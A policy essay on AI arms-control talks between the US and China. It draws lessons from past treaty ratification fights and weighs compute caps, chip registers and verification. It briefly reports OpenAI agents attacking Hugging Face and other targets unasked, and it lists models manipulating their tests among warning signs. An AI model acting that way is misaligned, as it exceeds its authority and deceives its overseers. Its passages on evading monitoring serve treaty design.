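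Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, eventually wants such an exchange of restraints. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as saying that one goal of the talks should be some constraints on China and modest ones on the United States. That makes him sound readier to deal than he is. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May summit, McGuire says that Beijing won't negotiate in good faith while it thinks it can catch up. He estimates that China is eight months behind and will produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms this year. He would tighten export controls until the gap reached 18 or 24 months, keep the dialogue narrowly on safety in the meantime, and negotiate once China feared American capabilities enough to want limits.

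His plan would enlarge China's win-set but probably shrink America's. A long American lead might make China more willing to negotiate, but the further ahead the United States is, the harder a president will find it to explain to the Senate why American companies should accept limits. The history of multiple warheads supports this worry. Miller (1984), in *Politics over Promise*, says that Nixon and Kissinger did not pursue a ban on them in SALT I, when the United States was ahead, in part because the defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs strongly opposed one. (Kissinger blamed the Soviets.) The Soviet Union then built its own.

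Technology analyst Paul Triolo, who doubted that the détente would deepen, proposes a "crisis management mechanism" that would fall between an exchange of practices and an arms control deal. The governments would agree on red lines for AI-enabled hacking, biological risks, autonomous military escalation, theft of models, and use of AI by terrorists or other outside groups. MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote the proposal, think it is too much for the next phase. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), which draws on Triolo's work, forecasts one to two years of building layers of technical channels, political oversight and a few narrow confidence-building measures, rather than a single treaty.

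The Asia Society mainly argues that, in both the United States and China, the officials with authority are not the ones who can test advanced models. It says this gap is why the two countries' first AI dialogue, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not survive the change of American administration. MacCarthy, Schonander and McGuire say that America sent technical experts while China sent diplomats, whereas the Asia Society says that generalists ran the American side too. On either account, the next meeting needs people who understand the models and can also commit their governments.

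In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026), Harold Hongju Koh, formerly the State Department's chief lawyer, and Beatrice Walton say that the warnings of company leaders call for urgent legal efforts to regulate AI internationally. According to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, Koh belongs to a group of lawyers who wrote statements on how existing international law applies to cyber operations, each signed by more than 100 experts, and the group plans to turn to AI. Such statements offer a way round stalled negotiations because they need no ratification. They don't bind anyone, but they could give an official who wants to restrain a programme a legal argument to use inside the government.

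Opposition to the talks in Congress does not split neatly along party lines. Semafor quoted Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, who doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and expected a channel to involve theft of intellectual property. With critics like him in the party opposing the president, a formal treaty on AI would start well short of the 67 Senate votes it needs. Triolo's mechanism looks like the best use of the legal forms now available, because it requires neither country to slow down and still settles in advance what each will treat as an emergency. It would not limit anyone's computing power. Such limits will need approval from Congress, and many treaties have failed there or in other parliaments.

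### Versailles, 1919–20

The Treaty of Versailles ended the First World War with Germany and created the League of Nations. President Woodrow Wilson negotiated it himself. Republicans had just won control of the Senate, but he took no senator to Paris, and the only Republican among the five American commissioners was a retired diplomat.

In March 1919, during the peace talks, 37 Republican senators and senators-elect declared that they could not accept the League as proposed. That was more than enough to defeat a treaty in the 96-member Senate. Wilson went back to Paris and won some changes, including a right to withdraw, but not enough to satisfy the senators. Henry Cabot Lodge, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, drew up 14 reservations. The most important concerned Article X, which committed members to preserve one another's territory against aggression. Under Lodge's reservation,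 the United States would have no such obligation unless Congress approved it in each case.

Wilson refused and set off on a speaking tour to win over the public. He suffered a severe stroke on 2 October. On 19 November the Senate rejected the treaty with Lodge's reservations by 55 votes to 39, and without them by 53 to 38. It voted again on 19 March 1920, and the treaty with reservations won a majority, 49 to 35, but fell seven votes short of two-thirds. Wilson had told Democrats to vote no. Twenty-three of them did, joining 12 Republicans who wanted no League at all.

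In January 1920 Lord Grey, a former British foreign secretary who had just been on a mission to Washington, wrote in *The Times* of London that Britain should accept American membership of the League with reservations. In Putnam's terms, the British and American win-sets overlapped, so a deal was possible, but the president blocked it.

Historians still disagree about why the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles. Thomas Bailey (1945) put most of the blame on Wilson's orders to his own party. John Milton Cooper (2001) thinks that a healthy Wilson might have compromised and that the stroke destroyed his judgement. Lloyd Ambrosius attributes the defeat to a real disagreement about whether America should promise to defend other countries' borders. His explanation fits the 12 Republicans well, but it can't account for the Democrats, most of whom would have preferred the treaty with reservations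 to no treaty.

### Kyoto, 1997

The US Senate announced its terms for a climate agreement almost five months before governments finished the Kyoto Protocol. On 25 July 1997 it voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican. It advised the president not to sign any agreement that limited developed countries' emissions unless the agreement also set scheduled commitments for developing countries in the same period, or any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

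Governments had already agreed in Berlin in 1995 that the Kyoto Protocol would add no commitments for developing countries. American negotiators were therefore working towards a text that every voting senator had already opposed. In December 1997 Vice President Al Gore flew to Kyoto and told the American team to be more flexible. The protocol required the United States to cut emissions to 7 percent below their 1990 level by 2008–12 and required nothing comparable of China or India. President Clinton's administration signed it in November 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001.

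The political scientists Jon Hovi, Detlef Sprinz and Guri Bang later interviewed 26 people who had taken part in the talks or watched them closely. Some thought the negotiators had believed the Senate was bluffing. There was even more support for the view that the administration had given up on ratification and wanted an agreement that would make it look good on climate. If so, Clinton and Gore got a win at home from a treaty they did not expect the United States to join, and the other governments were left with a protocol that never covered the largest emitter of the time.

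### The test ban, 1999

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would extend the 1963 ban to underground tests. Kennedy wanted a full ban in 1963, but Miller writes that he settled for a partial one because he could not persuade the Joint Chiefs and did not think the Senate would act without them. Clinton signed the full ban in September 1996 and submitted it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, by then chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings on it until the Senate had dealt with Kyoto and changes to the ABM Treaty.

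In the summer of 1999 all 45 Democratic senators demanded action on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Jon Kyl and other opponents had spent months quietly counting votes and had more than the 34 they needed to block it. At the end of September Trent Lott, the majority leader, suddenly offered a vote within two weeks, and Democrats accepted.

Senate committees held their hearings on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty within a few days. The directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories gave hedged answers on whether America could keep its warheads reliable indefinitely without testing. Newspapers reported that the CIA could not be sure of detecting very small Russian tests. Clinton asked for a postponement, as did 62 senators in a joint letter, but a few conservatives objected and Lott, the majority leader, let the vote go ahead. On 13 October 1999 the treaty lost by 48 votes to 51,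 with Byrd voting "present" and only four Republicans in favour.

Bower compares the Senate's 1999 rejection of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty with its approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention two and a half years earlier. Clinton was president for both votes, the Senate had 55 Republicans and 45 Democrats each time, and the public strongly supported both treaties. Bower argues that a treaty needs a president who steadily leads a coalition inside the Senate, and that for much of his time in office Clinton did not do this and let opponents take the lead.

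The comparison is imperfect. The Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations had negotiated the chemical treaty, the chemical industry campaigned for it, and the United States was already destroying its chemical weapons. The test ban had no comparable industry support, and the weapons laboratories were lukewarm. The House had also impeached Clinton between the two votes. Kyl and his allies have always said that they beat the test ban on its merits, and the laboratory directors' testimony gives that claim some support. Still, 62 senators wanted more time, and Clinton's side should never have agreed to schedule a vote that fell 19 votes short.

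The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only when all 44 countries on a list have ratified it, so a single legislature can hold up everyone. This rule made the treaty's defeat in the US Senate more damaging, and the treaty has never taken effect. The United States nevertheless kept to its own moratorium on explosive nuclear tests for more than three decades after 1992, which was parallel national action by default.

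### START II, 1993–2002

Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, signed START II on 3 January 1993, 17 days before Bush left office. It would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 strategic warheads and banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The US Senate approved it by 87 votes to 4 in January 1996.

The obstacle to ratifying START II was the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, where Communists and nationalists were strong. Land-based missiles with multiple warheads were the core of the Russian force, while the American force relied far more on submarines. Russia would have had to scrap those missiles, its best weapons, and build hundreds of new single-warhead ones, which it could not afford, to reach the numbers the treaty allowed. In 1997 Clinton and Yeltsin tried to solve this problem by giving Russia until 2007 to finish the cuts and promising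 lower limits in a later treaty.

By then other disputes were also affecting the vote. Russian legislators objected to NATO's expansion. They shelved a vote in December 1998 after American and British air strikes on Iraq, and another the following spring after NATO began bombing Yugoslavia. Analysts disagree about how much these events mattered and how much they gave opponents a respectable excuse.

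Vladimir Putin got START II through the Duma on 14 April 2000, by 288 votes to 131, after elections had weakened the Communists. The Duma approved it on the condition that the United States first ratify the 1997 extension and a set of agreements on the ABM Treaty. Clinton had never sent those to the Senate, where supporters of missile defence would have voted them down. In June 2002, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which never took effect even though the Senate and the Duma had both approved it.

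### Design, handling and timing

A ratification failure is one of design if the text lay outside some country's win-set, so that no amount of skill would have passed it unchanged. It is one of handling if a ratifiable deal existed and the leader lost it, and one of timing if an election, an illness or an outside crisis ended an earlier chance to ratify.

| Agreement | Decisive vote | Design | Handling | Timing |
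|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles | 49–35 in March 1920, seven short | Article X cost some votes | **Main cause.** Wilson rejected reservations that the allies could have accepted. | Wilson's stroke |
| Kyoto | 95–0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution, with no vote on the protocol | **Main cause.** It left out the commitments that the Senate had asked for. | The administration signed anyway | Little |
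| Test ban | 48–51 | Verification doubts, and a rule that one country can block | **Main cause.** Supporters accepted a vote that they had not counted. | Months after the impeachment trial |
| START II | 288–131 in the Duma, with conditions | Banned Russia's main weapons | Clinton held back the linked agreements | **Main cause.** Seven years of delay let other disputes pile up. |

The entries for main cause are judgements. The one for START II is the least certain, because a treaty that suited Russia better might have passed before the disputes arose.

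The Senate's two-thirds rule, usually the first explanation offered, decided only one of these results. Versailles with its reservations won a simple majority but not two-thirds. The test ban fell short even of a majority, Kyoto had no declared supporters on the Senate's terms, and the Duma approved START II by majority vote.

Partisanship also fails as a single explanation. It best explains the test ban vote, where all but four Republicans voted no, yet 29 Republicans in a Senate with the same party balance had voted for the chemical treaty. Both parties opposed the likely Kyoto text, and the president's own party cast the votes that defeated the compromise on the Treaty of Versailles. Partisanship makes each mistake more damaging, since a president who needs a dozen or more opposition senators can't recover from losing a few.

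### Warning signs and steps to take

A drafter can see most of these failures coming. The signs that preceded them were public, or easy to find out:

- Enough legislators to block the deal have put an objection in writing before the text is final, as in 1919 and 1997.
- A committee chairman refuses hearings for years, and then the leadership offers a quick vote.
- The officials who would have to certify that the agreement is safe give hedged answers.
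- The legislature makes its approval depend on a different agreement that has problems of its own.
- The leader says that any change to the text is a defeat.

When a treaty seems likely to fail ratification, the best response is usually to renegotiate or wait. Clinton was right to ask the Senate in 1999 to delay its vote on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but Senate Democrats had already agreed to the date.

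Consulting potential blockers before signing can make ratification easier. Franklin Roosevelt, who had watched Wilson fail to get the Treaty of Versailles through the Senate, put Tom Connally and Arthur Vandenberg, the leading Democrat and Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, in the delegation that negotiated the United Nations Charter. The Senate approved the Charter in July 1945 by 89 votes to 2. In 1985 the Senate set up a bipartisan group to observe the arms talks in Geneva, and the INF Treaty later passed easily. Bower notes that accommodating every key senator's demands can make the international deal impossible, but it is better to learn this while the text can still change. For an AI agreement, those to consult would include sceptics on chip exports, the National Security Agency and the companies whose models the agreement covers.

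**An agreement needs endorsers who understand the technology.** The laboratory directors could have saved the test ban or at least narrowed the loss. The closest counterpart for AI is the government's testing centre, and its standing is weak. The Asia Society reports that in April 2026 the White House pushed out the centre's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. An office whose director can be removed that quickly is unlikely to reassure senators. An agreement that depends on test results needs a backer with a secure position, perhaps a national laboratory or a former defence official, and that backer needs access to the evidence long before a hearing.

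An agreement that needs votes in Congress would do best to arrive in the first half of 2027, after new members take their seats in January and before the presidential campaign, in which candidates will be attacking one another's records by early 2028. Earlier arms control treaties had worse timing: SALT II drifted into an election year, and START II was signed by a president about to leave office. An agreement that can't be ready by then might start as a political commitment, with the binding parts to follow, provided that nobody describes the commitment as a future treaty and alarms the legislators whose votes it will need.

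Signatories should avoid boasts that damage the other leader. After the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy told his officials not to claim a victory. Reopening a deal can also damage the other leader. When Carter proposed in March 1977 to go beyond the limits agreed at Vladivostok, the Soviets privately told his administration that Brezhnev had "spilled political blood" for those limits, according to Miller. A leader who has fought that hard for a deal can't easily defend a new one to the same colleagues.

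Xi may face a similar difficulty. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists think Soviet concessions in arms control contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. An American official who advertises a Chinese concession confirms those strategists' fears. When Treasury Secretary Bessent announced the understanding on military AI in a television interview, he also said that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind" and that American labs must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne. He was reassuring Americans who distrust the talks, and they needed it, but he could have told them that American officers would keep control of American weapons, a win that takes nothing from Xi. The two governments could agree on a few such statements before the presidents meet again in Miami in mid-December.

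## Compute limits that rivals can both defend

Trump and Xi would give up little by promising to keep officers in charge of weapons, but a compute limit would impose losses on both countries that companies, armies and voters could measure. Neither government has proposed a figure, and the ceilings researchers suggest for a single training run differ by a factor of a thousand.

### What a limit can count

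A limit can apply to one training run, to all the chips a country holds, to the size of a data centre, or to how fast any of these may grow.

Developers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations that chips perform. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time gives an estimate of the total. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which can do about a thousand trillion of these calculations a second. Sixteen H100s running at full speed for a week perform about 10²² (a one followed by 22 zeros). A developer could try to lower the total by splitting the training into stages or by using less precise calculations, which chips do faster. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) blocks both methods by setting a separate ceiling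 for later training and counting the calculations in whichever way gives the higher total.

To count a country's chips, negotiators can convert each one into H100-equivalents, so that a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. They also need a rule for which country each chip counts against. If an American company owns a chip in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese firm, the chip could count against any of the three countries.

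A data centre's power draw is a rough measure of its size, since 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 10 megawatts. Outsiders can observe power draw more easily than anything inside the building. An operator could still spread the work over several small sites, so Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if a fast enough connection links them.

Growth in the number of chips is probably the easiest to count, because so few companies make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a review of eight proposals, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

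### How far apart the two countries are

The size of the American lead depends on what one counts. The UN panel's figures for the largest supercomputers give the United States a 75 percent share and China 15 percent, a lead of five to one. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count by the research group Epoch AI, which attributes 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China, or between 5 and 6 percent. McGuire's estimate of 2 percent for China's production this year implies an American lead of fifty to one in new chips.

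Each figure has gaps. The owners of hundreds of thousands of chips, perhaps millions, are unknown, and some of those chips may be in China. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Each government will prefer the count that suits its argument, so the parties need to agree on how to count before they discuss a ratio.

### Ten million units against three million

Suppose country A holds 10 million units of computing power and country B holds 3 million. These numbers are invented, and they flatter B compared with the real ones. The negotiators consider four limits:

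- **An equal ceiling of 5 million.** A must give up half its chips, while B may grow by two-thirds.
- **An equal cut of 20 percent.** A keeps 8 million and B keeps 2.4 million.
- **Equal additions of 1 million a year.** After three years A has 13 million and B has 6 million.
- **A common cap on each training run.** Let a unit-month be one unit working for one month, and set the cap at 3 million unit-months. A was planning a run of 6 million and must halve it. B's largest planned run is 2 million, so nothing changes for B yet.

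| Limit | A's leader claims | A's opponents reply | B's leader claims | B's opponents reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling | "Nobody may have more than we do." | "We scrapped 5 million units while they went on building." | "We are equals at last." | "We could have passed 5 million without a treaty." |
| Equal cut | "Both sides gave up a fifth, and we still lead." | "We gave up 2 million units and they gave up 600,000." | "Both sides gave up a fifth." | "You signed away our chance to catch up." |
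| Equal additions | "We will stay 7 million ahead." | "You let them double." | "We may build as much as they do." | "We will always be 7 million behind." |
| Cap per run | "We keep every chip we own." | "You let them catch up with our best models." | "The same rule binds both of us." | "They can do 40 such runs a year and we can do 12." |

The equal ceiling fails in A because companies there would have to switch off equipment they have paid for. The equal cut fails in B because it makes a lower rank permanent, which is why the 5:5:3 naval ratio failed in Japan. B's security officials would also ask why a country with less than a third of its rival's chips should give up any.

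Equal additions and a cap on each training run both let each leader truthfully claim a win, and neither requires anyone to destroy chips. The cap holds back the most capable models but leaves A free to use its larger stock for smaller experiments and for customers, while equal additions slow all AI work a little. A would probably find the cap easier to accept if its main fear was an accident during training, and B would accept it easily if its own plans stayed below the limit. Negotiators should still check what B plans for the following year, because if B never intends to reach the cap, A's opponents will say, correctly, that only A has given anything up.

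### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligence built too soon could end in human extinction. Their draft combines a cap on each run with controls on chips:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or retrain an existing one with more than 10²³.
- A developer who wants to use more than 10²² must show inspectors the code and data, and needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
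- Within 120 days, each country moves every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites. It gives a technical body a register of these clusters and updates it at least every 90 days.
- Governments restrict research that would advance superintelligence or make the limits impossible to check.
- The United States and China run the executive council, and each has a veto.

A cap on each event has a precedent. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests with yields above 150 kilotons, whatever the size of their arsenals.

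MIRI's cap would be much harder to sell than that one. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models already trained above its limit of 10²⁴ by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, at about three times the limit. The rule is the same for both countries, but the one with better models and more chips gives up more by stopping, and Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty cedes the American lead.

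Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the requirement for approval would reach projects that a university could afford. An American opponent could truthfully say that a Chinese official would have a veto over research at an American university. China's security services would have to accept American inspectors with access to Chinese companies' training data. Allowances for medicine and self-driving cars would reduce the effect on industry but would not answer either complaint.

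Scher and colleagues accept that no government wants their treaty now, and propose smaller steps toward it, starting with transparency. The full text is more useful as a draft to keep ready for after a serious accident, when legislators might accept inspectors they would refuse today.

Other proposals set higher ceilings. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block runs above its ceiling through licences, export controls or hardware settings. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison lists that ceiling as 10²⁵ FLOP, and lists 10²⁷ FLOP for one proposal by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and another by Anthony Aguirre.

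### The slowdown that company leaders proposed

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government to develop tools for slowing AI if that became necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). On 12 September the head of Anthropic went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that companies needed an extra year or two to learn to control it. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

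Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check compliance. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

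*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Some of the support was qualified. According to White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction but wanted to reassess parts of the plan. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent evaluators but said that a handful of companies should not control the technology.

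Neither government was interested in an AI slowdown. On 14 September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and a spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering", according to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026). Trump's stated reason was that China would quickly catch up, as TechRadar reported in *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Forlini found that many people in China saw the slowdown as another way to protect America's lead, like the controls on chip exports.

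Both suspicions are reasonable, because the effect of a slowdown depends on its form. A cap on the largest runs would hold back the leader and help China close the gap. If every country could increase its chip stock by the same percentage, the gap would widen, because the leader would add more chips each year. If a proposal doesn't specify the form, each government can assume the one that would hurt it most.

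Amodei repeated that the United States should not sell China advanced chips, which made it harder for Chinese officials to see any gain in his proposal. He also has a commercial interest in a slower race. Brosi Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that the letter was an attempt to hang on to "a vanishing market lead". The essay's safety argument could still be right, but a Chinese leader can't easily defend a limit that a leading American company proposed along with an embargo.

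Leaders in both capitals still have arguments for limits that they could use at home. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party through cyberattacks and biased information, White reported. His service is the one most likely to refuse inspections, so Xi could cite the warning to argue for limits with his own hardliners. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause, partly answers Trump's fear of China catching up. In the model, the country behind advances partly by its own research and partly by learning from the leader. It has less left to learn as it gets closer, so a leader who pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of the lead suggests. This is only a model, but an American president could use it to argue for limits in terms that sceptics already use.

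At the end of September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the administration's terms for the companies: press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that Congress pass a law that would include a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. If such a law passed, an American negotiator could offer China a limit that American companies already had to obey. A 2020 law prepared for the Kigali Amendment in the same way.

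### Agreeing when to brake

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks that negotiating a permanent speed limit is a mistake. She formerly led Israel's authority against money laundering. Her suggestion is that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, and on which development steps must slow or stop when the signs appear. The signs could include:

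- AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research without human help
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in the use of chips
- ways of building AI that leave humans much less able to see what it is doing

Wagman wants the chance of getting caught and the consequences of cheating to be great enough that both governments prefer to comply, though she does not expect perfect checks.

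Leaders would find this easier to sell than any of the four limits in the example, because neither country gives up anything until the danger appears. Trump could say he had accepted no cap on American AI, and Xi could say China had accepted no permanent lower rank.

The hardest part is deciding which country has to stop after a warning. The country with the best models will probably set off the warning first. If it must stop alone, its rival catches up, and its leader has signed the slowdown that Trump rejected. If both must stop, the weaker country has to halt its work because of a problem in its rival's laboratory. As a compromise, a warning in either country could pause the largest runs in both for 60 days, during which the country with the problem would have to explain it to the other. The weaker country would lose two months on its largest runs but learn something it could not have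 found out for itself.

The signs also differ in how easily a rival could confirm them. An outsider might notice a surge in chip use, but only people inside a company would see a model trying to cheat on a test. A first agreement could start with chip use, since an American president could not defend to the Senate an agreement that relied on China to report on itself.

### Checking without giving everything away

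Governments could check compliance with a compute limit by registering chips, monitoring sites or having the chips keep records. As with weapons inspections, each method has to reveal cheating without exposing too much other information.

A chip register would record where each chip is, from the factory through testing and packaging to the data centre where it ends up. Inspectors could compare the register with what they find there. Koopmanschap and Barten think the parties could do this now for new chips, because production is concentrated. Chips that companies have already bought are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million may remain unaccounted for even after further tracing. Rivals could also use the register to locate a country's computing power, so armies would regard it as a list of targets. Military and intelligence sites will be the hardest to include.

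Site monitoring starts with satellites, which can operate without anyone's permission. Large data centres stand out because of their cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a computer program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Inside a declared site, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun part of a job to check the operator's description of it. These methods can expose training techniques and customers' data, so companies and security agencies will resist them more than satellites. Inspectors know how to count and seal equipment, but they have much less experience of telling one kind of computing job from another without seeing its contents.

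Records kept on the chips could reveal the least. In a design the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer later has to show inspectors that the training run it declared would have produced those snapshots. Other designs make a chip stop working unless its owner regularly loads a new licence. Scher and colleagues judge that remote checks of this kind are at an early stage and owners could probably get round them, for example by not updating the chip's software. Whoever issues the licences can also switch off someone else's data centre. Chinese officials who already fear depending on American chips would be unlikely to accept that unless both countries controlled the licences.

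The lower the limit, the better the checks need to be. The next table shows how long a hidden site would take to exceed each proposed limit. It assumes H100s running nonstop at full speed, so real sites would take longer, often more than twice as long.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | To reach 10²⁴ FLOP | To reach 10²⁵ | To reach 10²⁷ | Could satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | 320 years | No, it fits in a shipping container |
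| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years | Rarely, since its cooling looks like a hospital's |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years | Usually, unless the owner disguises it |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months | Yes, and it is hard to disguise |

MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ requires inspectors to find sites that satellites would miss, so its draft relies on whistleblowers, interviews and a register of even small clusters. A ceiling of 10²⁷ needs far less inspection, because only a very large site could break it within a few months. Negotiators who want an agreement they can defend soon should probably start with the higher ceiling, although it is less safe because it would allow much more powerful models.

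The estimates in the last column are uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the figure of 10,000 chips comes from a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. They also don't explain how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what would happen if one caught the other violating the agreement.

### Trading chip access for limits

Chips are the obvious thing for Washington to offer. Looser export controls were among Xi's main requests in September, and a limit on training would be easier to defend in Beijing if he got them in return. Chips that China bought openly could also go straight into the register and into monitored sites, unlike smuggled ones. The longer the controls last, the more reason China has to build its own supply, which would leave Washington with less to trade.

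The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the controls in general. It traces them partly to compute governance, or controlling AI through its chips, and says policymakers have come to believe that only one country can win the competition. If that view is wrong, the controls do both countries considerable harm and achieve less than their supporters think.

The other side says the American position is strong because of the controls. Anthropic argues that innovation and export controls have given democracies a substantial lead in computing power, but that Chinese laboratories are not far behind in model quality. With more chips, those laboratories could close the remaining gap. In his November essay, Amodei wanted the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". McGuire would tighten the controls first and negotiate later.

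The stronger part of this case is that chip sales can't be reversed. If China left the agreement after a year, it would keep the chips it had bought, but the United States would lose the limits China had promised in return. In the invented example, if A sold B 600,000 units in return for a cap on training runs, B's stock would permanently grow by a fifth, while the cap would last only as long as B respected it. A's sceptics would be right to say that the deal had made a later breach more dangerous.

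Renting avoids most of this problem. A could let B's companies use 600,000 units in data centres in other countries, and cut them off within a day if B broke the limit. The operator could also monitor how much computing power each customer used, although B could still take home any model it had trained before the cut-off. But in November, Washington acted to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. It had security reasons, since companies can train a dangerous model on rented chips just as well as on chips at home. However, remote access was also the easiest kind for a negotiator to offer in stages and withdraw. Washington could still offer to relax those rules for companies that train only at monitored sites and below an agreed ceiling.

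Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, countries in the agreement could own and use AI chips under supervision, and countries outside it could not buy them. This resembles the trade rules of the Montreal Protocol and would give members a reason to stay. It would not satisfy American or Chinese sceptics at first, because Americans would see export controls ending for a rival, and Chinese officials would see their chip supply depending on good behaviour that Washington helps to judge.

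On the present evidence, selling advanced chips in exchange for a promise is a bad trade, but renting access to them in exchange for a limit that inspectors can check is worth exploring. At home, an American president could defend opening access after the register had worked for a year, but would struggle to defend it on the day of signing.

### When better algorithms outrun the limit

The most serious objection to any fixed cap is that developers keep getting more out of the same computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer under an unchanged cap could, after two years, train a model that would once have needed nine times as much computation. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the FLOP needed about sevenfold.

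A training cap also doesn't restrict the use of models that already exist. Companies can run them for longer or in greater numbers, and use them to do AI research. Scher and colleagues wanted governments to act before anyone had trained a dangerous system, and warned that after that point an agreement would also have to control how models are run. If Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up its own development, a cap on training alone would slow progress less than it would have in 2025. A limit on total chips, or on how many are added, would cover both training and running models, which is a good reason to combine it with the cap.

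One reply is to restrict the research, as MIRI's draft does. The draft relies partly on interviews to check compliance, since MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the work. An American government would have to defend limits on what scientists may study, probably in court, and Congress seems very unlikely to agree to them before an accident.

Another option is to let officials change the threshold. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could tighten it immediately for 30 days, after which both Washington and Beijing would have to approve the change. This is fast, but opponents in either country would say that an international official could shut down a national company's project overnight.

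A schedule of falling compute limits, written into the treaty, seems easiest to defend. Suppose the ceiling starts at 10²⁷ FLOP and falls by two-thirds each year, to match estimated progress in algorithms. Legislators would approve the whole schedule in one vote, so no leader would have to ask for a lower limit every year. The two governments could agree to slow the cuts if safety research caught up, which would give companies an incentive to advance that research. Without such an agreement, the cuts would go ahead.

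Even this schedule would work for only about two years unless inspectors get better at finding small sites, because lower ceilings are harder to check. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in four months would take about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the start. Reaching the lower ceiling in the same time would take about 11,000 after two years and about 3,700 after three. Satellites would probably miss a site with 3,700.

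Gan's model gives a similar answer for a different reason. If countries keep adding chips during a pause, a country that cheats can secretly reach the frontier sooner, leaving its rival less time to respond. In his example, cooperation holds until month 18.9. Verified safety research by both sides extends that to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. The exact months depend on his assumptions, but his argument gives some reason to limit new chips as well as training runs.

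Wagman's warning signs would still help after the numbers had gone out of date, because most of them concern what AI can do, not how much computing power went into it. A first agreement might therefore last two years, limit the size of the largest training runs, lower that limit on a set schedule, and allow each country the same number of additional chips. The countries could use the two years to agree on warning signs and test the register. An American president could say that China had accepted inspection and that America had kept its chips. Xi could say that China was free to build as many new chips as the United States. The president's opponents would point out that the American lead was shrinking in proportion, and Xi's that the gap in chips was as large as before. Both complaints would be true, but either country could leave after two years.

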